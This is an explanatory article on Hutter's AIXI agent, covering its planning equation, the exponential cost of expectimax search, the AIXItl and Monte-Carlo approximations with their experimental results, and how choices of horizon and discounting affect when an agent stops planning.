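# Why AIXI-style planning makes it hard to model oneself and to know when to stop thinking

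## What is AIXI, and how does it choose an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. The agent starts out ignorant of its world, weighs every hypothesis about it that a computer program can express, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The definition does not account for the computation needed to choose an action, and it treats the agent as separate from the world it plans about. These two features cause much of the difficulty in deciding how long a planner should think and in predicting a planner that is part of the world.

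Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in a March 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and expanded on it in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which describes how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities that govern its world, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which describes how to predict data when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter meant it as an ideal, not a design for a machine. He pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined that problem exactly. He proposed AIXI as such a definition. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he described it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm",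 since no program can simply compute its choices. Hutter, Quarel and Catt call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in the abstract of their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Agent and environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent is anything that takes in inputs and puts out actions, and the environment is whatever receives those actions and produces the inputs. In each cycle of interaction, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including the many that will never occur.

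Hutter illustrates this with a series of chess games in which each cycle is one move. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it wins a game and 0 at all other times. An agent that considered only its next reward would play very badly, because almost no move earns an immediate reward. The agent therefore needs a horizon, written h, which is the number of future cycles it looks ahead. Discounting limits foresight more gradually, by multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks with the delay. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines an "effective horizon" for a discounting agent as the point at which it can cut its planning short and still account for all but a chosen fraction of the available reward. If each further cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the chosen fraction is one per cent, the effective horizon is 44 cycles. AIXI's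 definition leaves open how to choose a horizon.

### Weighing every computable hypothesis

AIXI would only have to plan if it knew how its environment worked. Because it doesn't, it also needs a set of hypotheses about the environment and a way to weigh them.

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment come from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine works out its value for every input and then stops. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given its program, so one machine can run every program. For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, one cycle at a time. One program might encode the rules of chess and a particular opponent, while another might ignore the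 actions and print zeros for ever.

AIXI weights programs by Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior makes Occam's preference for simple explanations exact, while keeping every hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it. AIXI needs no separate learning mechanism. Whenever a percept arrives, it drops the programs that would have produced a different one, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The programs are all deterministic, but they can still model a noisy environment, because it behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

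Solomonoff proved that the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities behind a sequence if those probabilities are computable, and Hutter extended the result to environments that respond to actions. But good prediction does not guarantee good behaviour, because an agent can perfectly predict the results of the actions it takes and never learn what other actions would have led to. Aslanides and colleagues note that AIXI in general explores too little to perform optimally even in the long run, and that an unfortunate choice of prior can make it perform poorly permanently. AIXI is therefore ideal only in the sense that its actions are the best ones according to its own prior.

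### The equation

Write a<sub>k</sub> for the action in cycle k, e<sub>k</sub> for the percept that follows it, r<sub>k</sub> for the reward inside that percept, and m for the last cycle the agent cares about, so that the horizon is h = m − k + 1. U is the universal Turing machine. In Hutter's one-line form, with observation and reward folded together into the percept, AIXI's action in cycle k is

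$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum handles prediction. For one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from cycle 1 to cycle m, it adds up the weights of all programs that, given those actions, print exactly those percepts. The first k − 1 cycles are the real history, so a program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing, and the sum measures how plausible this particular future is. The weights may not add up to 1, but dividing all of them by the same number would not change which action scores highest.

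Everything to the left of that sum is planning. *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) splits a closely related formula in the same way and labels the halves "planning" and "learning". The bracket adds up the rewards of the story from now until cycle m. Outside the bracket, sums over percepts alternate with maximums over actions. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum picks the agent's best action at that point. The innermost pair deals with the final cycle, the next pair with the cycle before it, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value.

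This alternation is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of a chess program, which also looks ahead through a tree of moves. Expectimax takes a weighted average over the possible replies, whereas minimax assumes the opponent always picks the worst one for you. AIXI carries out only the first action of its plan, then receives a real percept, adds it to the history and recomputes the whole expression.

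Hutter assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite horizon. Together, these assumptions ensure that a best action exists. If several actions tie, AIXI can use any fixed rule to choose among them.

### Two doors

A small example shows why the order of the operations matters. A prize is behind one of two doors. In cycle 1 the agent can look, which reveals where the prize is, or wait, which reveals nothing. Neither action gives a reward. In cycle 2 the agent opens one door and receives a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not. Suppose the agent considers only two programs, "prize on the left" and "prize on the right", which are equally long, so each gets half the weight.

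| Plan | Reward if the prize is left | Reward if the prize is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then open left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look, then open left whatever you saw | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look, then open the door where you saw the prize | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, then open the other door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing "left" with "right" in the top two rows gives the same averages. Each of the agent's four fixed action sequences (look or wait, then left or right) averages 0.5. Only a plan that lets the second action depend on the first percept can average 1.

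Expectimax finds that plan by working backwards. Suppose the agent has looked and seen the prize on the left. This rules out the program "prize on the right", so opening left is worth 1, opening right is worth 0, and the maximum is 1. The maximum is also 1 if the agent saw the prize on the right. Averaging over the two possible sightings gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the value of looking. After waiting, both programs are still possible and either door is worth 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.5. The outermost maximum compares 1 with 0.5 and returns "look".

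If the agent had to choose both actions before averaging, both maxima would come before both sums, and the answer would fall to 0.5. Hutter's 2000 report proves the general point for two cycles. Hutter writes the later action as a function of the percept before it, and shows that choosing the best such function outside the sum gives the same result as choosing the best single action inside it. Alternating maxima and sums is therefore a search over policies, even though no policy appears in the formula.

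When AIXI is uncertain about its environment, it compares policies that specify how to act after each percept it might receive. Popular accounts often say that it considers "all sequences of h actions", but there are far more policies than sequences. The simplification is harmless only when the agent is certain which deterministic environment it is in, because it can then foresee every percept and a fixed sequence does as well as any policy.

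The doors example also shows why AIXI explores. The formula doesn't reward information itself, but looking has value because the plan accounts for what the agent will have learned by cycle 2. If "prize on the left" were one bit shorter than its rival, the weights would be ⅔ and ⅓, and waiting and then opening left would earn ⅔ on average. Looking would still earn 1, so a better initial guess lowers the value of looking from ½ to ⅓. With a horizon of 1, looking and waiting are both worth 0 in cycle 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Aslanides and Everitt show a similar effect of a short horizon with a scaled-down agent in a larger environment, a maze where two tiles give rewards at random, one more often than the other. The agent settles for a locally optimal policy because its horizon is too short for further exploration to seem worthwhile.

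### Two assumptions about the agent's place in the world

Aslanides and colleagues describe the interaction as a turn-based game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then produces a percept. The environment doesn't change while the agent computes. Cycles are numbered but have no duration, so a percept can depend on which actions the agent has taken but not on how long it took to choose them.

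Hutter made this separation deliberately and considered it one of the theory's key insights. With AIXI, in his words, "we are not talking about computation time", only about learning in as few cycles as possible. For example, the rule for decrypting a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, has a short description, so an agent that holds the public key needs very little experience to learn it. Applying the rule means finding the prime factors of an enormous number, which is extremely slow, but the equation doesn't include that time. Computation time does matter in practice, which is why Hutter also defined a time-limited variant, AIXItl. In the example of the two doors, looking is an action that uses up a cycle, and AIXI calculates its value exactly. But because thinking is not an action and uses up no cycles, the formula provides no way to calculate whether more of it would be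 worthwhile.

The other assumption is that the agent is not part of the environment. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division between mind and matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Such an agent is called dualistic. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment, which computes it and can change it, as the physical world does with any actual computer.

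AIXI's equation is dualist in that actions enter every hypothesis as inputs from outside, so the programs have to account for percepts but not for the agent's choices. Hutter's discussion of robots includes a case where this becomes a problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, with zero reward from then on. AIXI can represent the loss of reward, since some programs output zeros from a given cycle onwards. But the maxima in the formula still run to cycle m, so the plan has the agent choosing actions after the machine that computes them has shut down.

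## How much does planning over every course of action cost?

AIXI's formula requires the agent to examine every way the next h cycles could go. The number of ways grows exponentially with h, so although the calculation for two doors fits on a page, no computer could do it for most real problems.

### Counting the possibilities

In each cycle, the agent can choose among |A| actions and might receive any of |E| percepts. If both numbers are 2 and the horizon is 3 cycles, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 action sequences. A complete history also includes the percept received in each cycle, so each cycle can go in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and there are 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 histories.

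Policies are more numerous still. A deterministic policy needs one action for the first cycle, one for each of the 2 percepts that might follow, and one for each of the 4 pairs of percepts that might come before the third cycle. That makes 7 choices between two actions, or 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies. (This count ignores what a policy prescribes after actions that it would never take itself.)

| | 2 actions, 2 percepts, horizon 3 | 4 actions, 10 percepts, horizon 10 |
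|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| Complete histories | 64 | about 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Deterministic policies | 128 | a number with about 669 million digits |

AIXI's planning amounts to a search for the best policy, but expectimax doesn't have to compare every policy because it works backwards from the last cycle. The best final action after a given history depends only on that history, not on what the agent would have done if the percepts had been different. Expectimax can therefore choose each final action once and use that choice for every policy that can lead to that history. In the small example, it scores each of the 64 histories once and makes 21 choices: 16 in the third cycle, 4 in the second and 1 in the first. Scoring the policies one at a time would mean going through 8 percept sequences for each of 128 policies, or 1,024 histories in all.

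The planner must still score (|A| × |E|)<sup>h</sup> histories. In the larger example, a computer that scored a billion histories per second would need about four months to choose one action. Looking one cycle further ahead would multiply the time by 40, to about 13 years. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) calls the time required "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon.

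### Limiting the hypotheses

Each history also needs a probability. In AIXI's formula, that probability is a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, so no computer can work it out exactly. (Even a procedure that keeps revising its guesses will not in general settle on AIXI's actions, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved, though one exists for an agent that only has to come close to the best.)

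Hutter's first remedy was to keep only the hypotheses that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps. The time needed to choose one action is then of the order of

$$|A|^h\cdot|E|^h\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

where "of the order of" means up to some constant multiple. The first two factors count the histories. The factor 2<sup>l</sup> is roughly the number of programs of up to l bits, all of which may contribute to the probability of a history, and t is the time that each program may take. Converting each program's output into proper probabilities would add a further factor that grows with the length of the past, but a better organised calculation avoids it.

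The total is enormous even when programs are very short. A limit of 100 bits leaves room for only about a dozen characters of text, yet it allows about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, programs. Multiplying by the 10<sup>16</sup> histories of the larger example gives about 10<sup>46</sup> program runs for a single action. Prediction alone takes much less computation. Guessing only the next bit of a sequence has a horizon of 1, so the product of the first two factors is 4.

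For an agent that already knew its environment, and needed t steps to predict it, brute-force planning would take |A|<sup>h</sup> × |E|<sup>h</sup> × t steps. Not knowing the environment therefore multiplies the time by 2<sup>l</sup>. In Hutter's chess example, an agent given 2<sup>l</sup> times as long is superior to any brute-force minimax program that runs in time t. But this guarantee would be useless in practice even if the factor 2<sup>l</sup> did not matter, because a brute-force minimax program with a reasonable time limit is "a very poor player". The guarantee covers only programs that search the whole tree, which good chess programs don't do.

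The bound also assumes that some program of l bits can predict the environment within t steps. This is often reasonable for finding the lowest value of a function, but less so for strategic games, where the environment includes a skilled opponent, or for the chemistry of biomolecules.

### AIXItl

In the 2000 report, Hutter proposed to compete with cleverer rivals by running all programs within the limits on length and time and picking the best output. This became AIXItl. Its programs are candidate agents that read the history and output an action, instead of hypotheses about the environment. A candidate might search a tree by brute force or be a chess program with good shortcuts. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare, and says the new part is the rule for recognising the best output.

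The ideal rule would compare the rewards that the candidates can expect under the universal prior, but calculating those is as hard as calculating AIXI's action. Each candidate therefore has to output a number along with its action, namely an estimate of the reward it can expect from now until the horizon. Call this number its rating. Since a program can print any number it likes, ratings need a check. A program p is a "valid approximation" if it never overrates itself, that is, if

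$$w_k \le V_k^{\,p}\quad\text{in every cycle } k \text{ and after every history,}$$

where w<sub>k</sub> is the rating and V<sub>k</sub><sup>p</sup> is the expected reward from following p. A rating may be too low but never too high.

Programs that pass this test can come as close to the best possible value as you like. Such a program can go through the hypotheses one by one, add up the weighted rewards from those it finds to fit the history, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Rewards are never negative here, so the hypotheses it has not reached cannot lower the total. Wherever the program stops, it can therefore use the sum as its rating without overstating its value, and the sum approaches the optimum as the number of steps grows.

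AIXItl needs three limits before it starts: l for the length of the programs, t for their time per cycle, and l<sub>P</sub> for the length of proofs. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It generates every string of l<sub>P</sub> bits and checks whether the string encodes a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
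2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. It puts a cutoff on the others. If a program has not produced a rating and an action within t steps of a cycle, AIXItl stops it and replaces its output with a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far. The programs keep their working memory, so they can build on what they calculated in earlier cycles.
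5. It takes the action of the program with the highest rating.
6. It receives a percept and goes back to step 4.

Three candidate programs face the two doors. The first waits and opens the left door, and its rating of 0.5 equals its expected reward. The second looks and then opens the door where it saw the prize, which always earns 1, but its rating is only 0.4. The third opens a door at random and has a rating of 2. Step 1 excludes the third because no sound proof can justify its rating. The second's rating understates its reward, so AIXItl follows the first and earns, on average, half of what the second would earn.

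#### Costs and guarantee

Step 1 checks 2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup> strings at about l<sub>P</sub>² steps each, so the setup takes time of the order of l<sub>P</sub>² × 2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup>. Each cycle then takes time of the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t. The bound no longer depends on the horizon, because AIXItl itself never builds a tree. Any looking ahead happens inside the candidates, within their t steps.

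With a limit of 100 bits, a machine that ran 10<sup>18</sup> candidates per second would need about 40,000 years per cycle. The setup would take far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor 2<sup>l</sup> "unreasonably large" and thinks a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same conclusion because simulating even one person's surroundings would require far too large an l. It finds the same problem in a 2019 variant by Susumu Katayama, which replaces the limit on program length with a programming language in which every program stops.

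An optimality theorem shows that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that is at most l bits long, needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity no longer than l<sub>P</sub>. This means that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as the program's in every cycle and after every history. The theorem ranks programs by the reward they can guarantee, which may differ from the reward they receive. If a program within these limits could outperform humans and justify its ratings, AIXItl would match it, at up to 2<sup>l</sup> times the running time.

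Besides the running time, Hutter lists three limitations:

- AIXItl need not match programs that act well but cannot justify their actions with a high rating in reasonable time. Hutter doubts that complex good behaviour ever comes without some kind of justification, but accepts that it might not translate into an estimate of expected reward.
- The selected program can change from one cycle to the next, so a candidate must be able to continue what another one began. In chess it is very hard to take over someone else's strategy in the middle of a game, though it is easy to change players between games.
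- Some programs may be valid approximations without having a proof of it, or may have only proofs longer than l<sub>P</sub>.

The construction also doesn't determine how long to think, so somebody has to choose the cutoff t before AIXItl starts. A larger t lets in more candidates and can only improve the guarantee, but the theorem includes no tradeoff between that improvement and the extra time. AIXItl runs the whole set of candidates regardless of the stakes, whether one action is obviously best, all actions lead to the same reward, or a mistake would be disastrous. A candidate may finish early, but AIXItl still has to run the others before it can compare ratings.

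### Sampling the tree

One alternative to exhaustive search is to sample possibilities at random. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) proposed this for an agent that could still, in principle, represent any program. The proposal replaces AIXItl's proofs with statistical approximations, and the number of steps the agent's model can run for each input from the environment sets the time limit.

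Veness and colleagues gave up that generality and built an agent that could run on a 2011 workstation. They called it the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Like AIXI's formula, the agent has one part for planning and one for learning, but it replaces both of AIXI's versions.

It plans with an algorithm called ρUCT, which extends a method for searching game trees that had worked well in computer Go. Aslanides and Everitt note that AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, uses the same family of methods. ρUCT runs many simulations, each of which follows one imagined history from the present to the horizon. In each simulation, it picks an action, draws a percept at random according to the agent's current model of the environment, picks another action, and so on. When the simulation reaches a point that is not yet in the search tree, ρUCT adds the point and chooses random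 actions for the remaining cycles. It then adds up the rewards and updates the average reward stored at each point along the path.

Within the tree, ρUCT chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{h(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T(a)}}$$

where V̂(a) is the average reward found so far after action a, and h is the number of cycles left until the horizon. Rewards lie between α and β, so dividing by h(β − α) puts the average on a standard scale. T counts the visits to this point, T(a) counts how often a simulation has tried a here, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. Suppose that C is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through a point, 90 of them with one action and 10 with another. The bonuses, using natural logarithms, are 0.23 and 0.68, so the next simulation tries the neglected action unless its scaled average is more than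 0.45 lower. Most simulations end up on promising branches, while unpromising ones still receive an occasional visit.

As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the exact expectimax values, and the probability of picking an inferior action goes to zero. ρUCT is also an anytime algorithm, meaning it can stop after any simulation and return the action with the best average. The time for one simulation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, but the number of simulations needed for a good decision varies greatly from problem to problem.

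For learning, the agent replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, each of which predicts the next bit from at most the D most recent bits. The mixture gives more weight to small trees, which preserves some of AIXI's preference for simplicity. Adding up the trees' predictions one by one would take time on the order of 2 to the power 2<sup>D</sup>. Context tree weighting, a data-compression method, computes the same sum in time proportional to D.

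#### Results

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. The agent first explored, partly at random, using 500 simulations per decision. They then switched off the random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. It came close to the best possible score on eight of the problems, using the following resources.

| Problem | Horizon in training | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Search time per decision | Average reward per cycle |
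|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
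| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Scores can't be compared between rows because each problem has its own rewards. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.06. The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems, but it generally needed more computation per decision.

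Tiger is a noisy version of the two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 each time it listens. Listening gives the tiger's correct position 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to 97 per cent and the expected reward for opening that door rises to about 6.7, so the agent should listen at least twice. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, learns from listening only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door.

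A comparison with a simpler planner shows how much ρUCT's search tree contributed. The simpler planner ran the same number of simulations over the same horizon, but compared only the first actions and chose later ones at random. On Extended Tiger, where the order of several actions matters, it averaged a reward of −0.97, against 3.97 for ρUCT, and on rock-paper-scissors it averaged 0.20 against 0.25. On the other six problems the two scored the same or nearly the same. Veness and colleagues suspect that these modest problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning many steps ahead.

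The ninth problem was a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. With 4 actions and observations of 16 bits, a tree four cycles deep could have up to 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> branches, even without counting different rewards. While learning, the agent simulated 500 paths per decision. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets Pac-Man eat them. Its score improved with experience and with more simulations.

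The agent has two main limitations. It can learn only environments that are predictable from a limited stretch of recent history, which rules out realistic images and sound. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its future reward, but this agent usually doesn't plan far enough ahead to account for that benefit, so it also needs to explore at random.

The time limit still comes from outside the agent. ρUCT repeats its simulations "until out of time", and the number it needs varies widely between games. Tiger needed 100 times as many per decision as the 1D maze. The experimenters found these numbers by trying different amounts of search. The agent could not work them out itself, or run fewer simulations for an easy decision than for a hard one within the same game.

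### What has followed

These results are 15 years old, and later work has exposed the method's limits. Aslanides and colleagues applied ρUCT to agents in a 10 × 10 maze, typically with 600 simulations per action and a horizon of 6 cycles. Each cycle of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, so an agent would have to plan 459 cycles ahead to cover 99 per cent of the available discounted reward. Six cycles cover less than 6 per cent. The agents sensed only which neighbouring tiles were walls, so many places looked alike, and the planner wasted simulations on circular routes.

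They also tried Thompson sampling, which plans with one hypothesis at a time, drawn at random according to its current weight. This avoids consulting the whole mixture. It did worse than the AIXI approximation when both had 600 simulations, partly because it often aimed for a reward beyond its horizon. The gap narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10. Comparing the methods by number of simulations had not accounted for some simulations taking more computation than others.

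Tree sampling remains a standard substitute for expectimax in this research, and *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still recommends it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls practical approximations of AIXI a key area of interest. An agent can also avoid the tree altogether. Self-AIXI, for example, learns to predict its own actions and so approximates AIXI "without exhaustive search" (*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, 2025).

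Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further and drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward over the next H cycles for each available action, based on the totals that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally tries one at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal behaviour as its designer wishes, if its class of predictors includes the correct one. They also tested a computable approximation.

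AIQI needs only one prediction per action in each cycle, which removes the factor (|A| × |E|)<sup>h</sup>. The ideal agent still has to weigh a vast class of predictors, however, and it relies on experience instead of a search tree. AIXI can calculate the consequences of an action it has never taken, but AIQI has to wait H cycles to find out what an action led to. The designer also has to fix H in advance.

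## Why does AIXI's definition not say when to stop?

AIXI's equation contains a last cycle, m, after which the agent ignores rewards. This limits how far ahead the agent plans, not how long it computes. An agent that only has to guess the next bit of a sequence plans just one cycle ahead, but AIXI's formula still requires it to add up the weights of infinitely many programs. An agent certain to receive a reward of 1 in each of the next million cycles can plan over all of them and still work out the total in one step.

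### How far ahead to plan

Hutter called the horizon, m, the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI and considered several ways to choose it. The simplest is to set m to the agent's lifetime. This is correct if the lifetime is known, but it often isn't, because people decide how long to run an agent by watching how well it does.

Another option is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each cycle of delay. If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each cycle, this correctly accounts for the risk that the agent won't survive to receive the reward. Otherwise the designer has to choose γ, which also sets a time scale. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures this time scale as the number of cycles that carry half of the total weight, which is 14 for γ = 0.95. Any such time scale is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves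 ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

The horizon can also grow with age. If a reward in cycle k has a weight of about 1/k², an agent in cycle k has an effective horizon of about k more cycles. Hutter remarks that people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. He preferred a more farsighted rule, which gives cycle k the weight 2<sup>−K(k)</sup>, where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. With this rule, the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

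### Immortal agents are lazy

An infinite horizon would avoid the need to choose a finite horizon m. The total reward may then be infinite, but Hutter found a definition that always yields an action. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one is the best choice for infinitely many values of m, and the agent takes such an action.

He also found an example in which this goes badly wrong. Suppose that √l days of work in a row entitle an agent to l days of holiday afterwards, so that 10 days of work earn 100 days off. A day of holiday brings a reward of 1 and a day of work brings 0. An agent that lives for m days does best to work for the first s days and rest for the remaining s², where s + s² = m. With a lifetime of 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it alternated between 2 days of work and 4 days off, it would collect only about 73. In general, the best total is

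$$s^2 = m+\tfrac12-\sqrt{m+\tfrac14}$$

As m grows, work takes up a smaller share of the agent's life, but the holiday starts later. The agent works for 10 days if it lives for 110, for 100 days if it lives for 10,100, and for 1,000 days if it lives for about a million. If m is infinite, it works for ever and never receives any reward, which is the worst possible result. Hutter summed this up as "immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in this example never stops working.

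The agent in this example knows the rule perfectly, so ignorance isn't the cause of the problem. Hutter expected AIXI to behave the same way once it had learned the rule. Maximising the average reward per cycle instead of the total doesn't help either. A finite number of cycles doesn't change an average over infinitely many, so the agent could waste its first million cycles without lowering its score.

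### A horizon that moves with the agent

A designer could instead fix h, so that the agent always looks the same number of cycles ahead, as many game-playing programs do. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls AIXI's finite horizon "both arbitrary and disconcerting" and illustrates the problem with a button. Pressing it costs 1 now, pays 10 after h steps and costs 100 one step later. (Soares counts the horizon from the step after the press, so the payment falls just inside it and the penalty just outside.)

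An agent with horizon h values a press at 10 − 1 = 9, although its full effect is −91. It keeps pressing even after it has learned exactly how the button works, and ends up losing 91 in every cycle. It never plans to press more than once, because the reward from a press in the next cycle would arrive beyond the current horizon. Its best plan is therefore always to press now and then stop. One cycle later, the horizon has moved, and the agent presses again for the same reason.

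Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, explain what goes wrong. They call an agent's discounting time consistent if the agent never has a reason to abandon its earlier plan merely because time has passed. Write d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup> for the weight that the agent gives, in cycle k, to a reward in cycle t. They prove that discounting is time consistent exactly when

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

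where α<sub>k</sub> is a number that may depend on k but not on t. The weights may shrink or grow as the agent ages, provided that they all do so in proportion, because only their ratios affect which plan is best. A moving horizon breaks this condition because it gives the same future cycle a weight of 0 today and 1 tomorrow. If weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But weights can also be tied to the cycle itself, which makes a growing horizon possible without changes of plan.

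| Rule | Weight of a reward in cycle t | Cycles until half the weight has gone by, from cycle k | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | half the remaining lifetime | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next h cycles, then 0 | h/2 | No |
| Geometric | γ<sup>t</sup> | constant (14 if γ = 0.95) | Yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | k | Yes |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | about k² | Yes |

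The button example is therefore an objection only to versions of AIXI with a moving horizon. An agent with a known lifetime would press the button once, timed so that the reward arrives in its last cycle and the penalty would come after its end. An agent with geometric discounting would never press it. If γ is at least 0.1, the discounted penalty cancels or outweighs the discounted reward. If γ is smaller, the discounted reward is less than the 1 lost by pressing.

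Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a moving horizon leads to endless delay. An agent can collect a single reward in any cycle, and the reward is ½ in cycle 1, ⅔ in cycle 2, ¾ in cycle 3 and so on. With a horizon of 2, the agent always sees a slightly larger reward one cycle away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, it collects the reward of ¾ in cycle 3.

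Such failures seem to be rare in practice. Lattimore and Hutter attribute this to most strategic games not having rewards of this kind. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in geometric weights, can reduce the agent's reward only slightly. An agent that knows its priorities will change can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game, but it must then predict its own future choices.

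In 2003, Hutter was not sure whether the horizon would turn out to be a central problem for planning in general or would hardly matter as long as it was very large and simple to describe, such as 2 to the power 2<sup>16</sup> (a number with 19,729 digits).

### Guesses that eventually settle

Even with the horizon settled, the agent still has to work out which action is best. A value that is not computable may still be limit computable, which means that some program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach it. Write f(x) for the correct answer to a question x, and φ(x, k) for the program's guess at stage k. Then

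$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x)$$

Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that φ is an anytime algorithm. Its latest guess will be close to the truth if φ has run long enough, but you may not know how long that is.

The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. You can run the program and guess "no", then switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide the question for every program. While the guess is "no", you can't generally tell whether the program will run for ever or stop later.

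The same is true of AIXI's predictions. To estimate the probability of a history, a computer can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that prints the history. The total can only rise, but programs still running might add to it, so the computer can't calculate how much is missing. The probability of the next percept is one such total divided by another, so estimates of it can go up or down before they settle.

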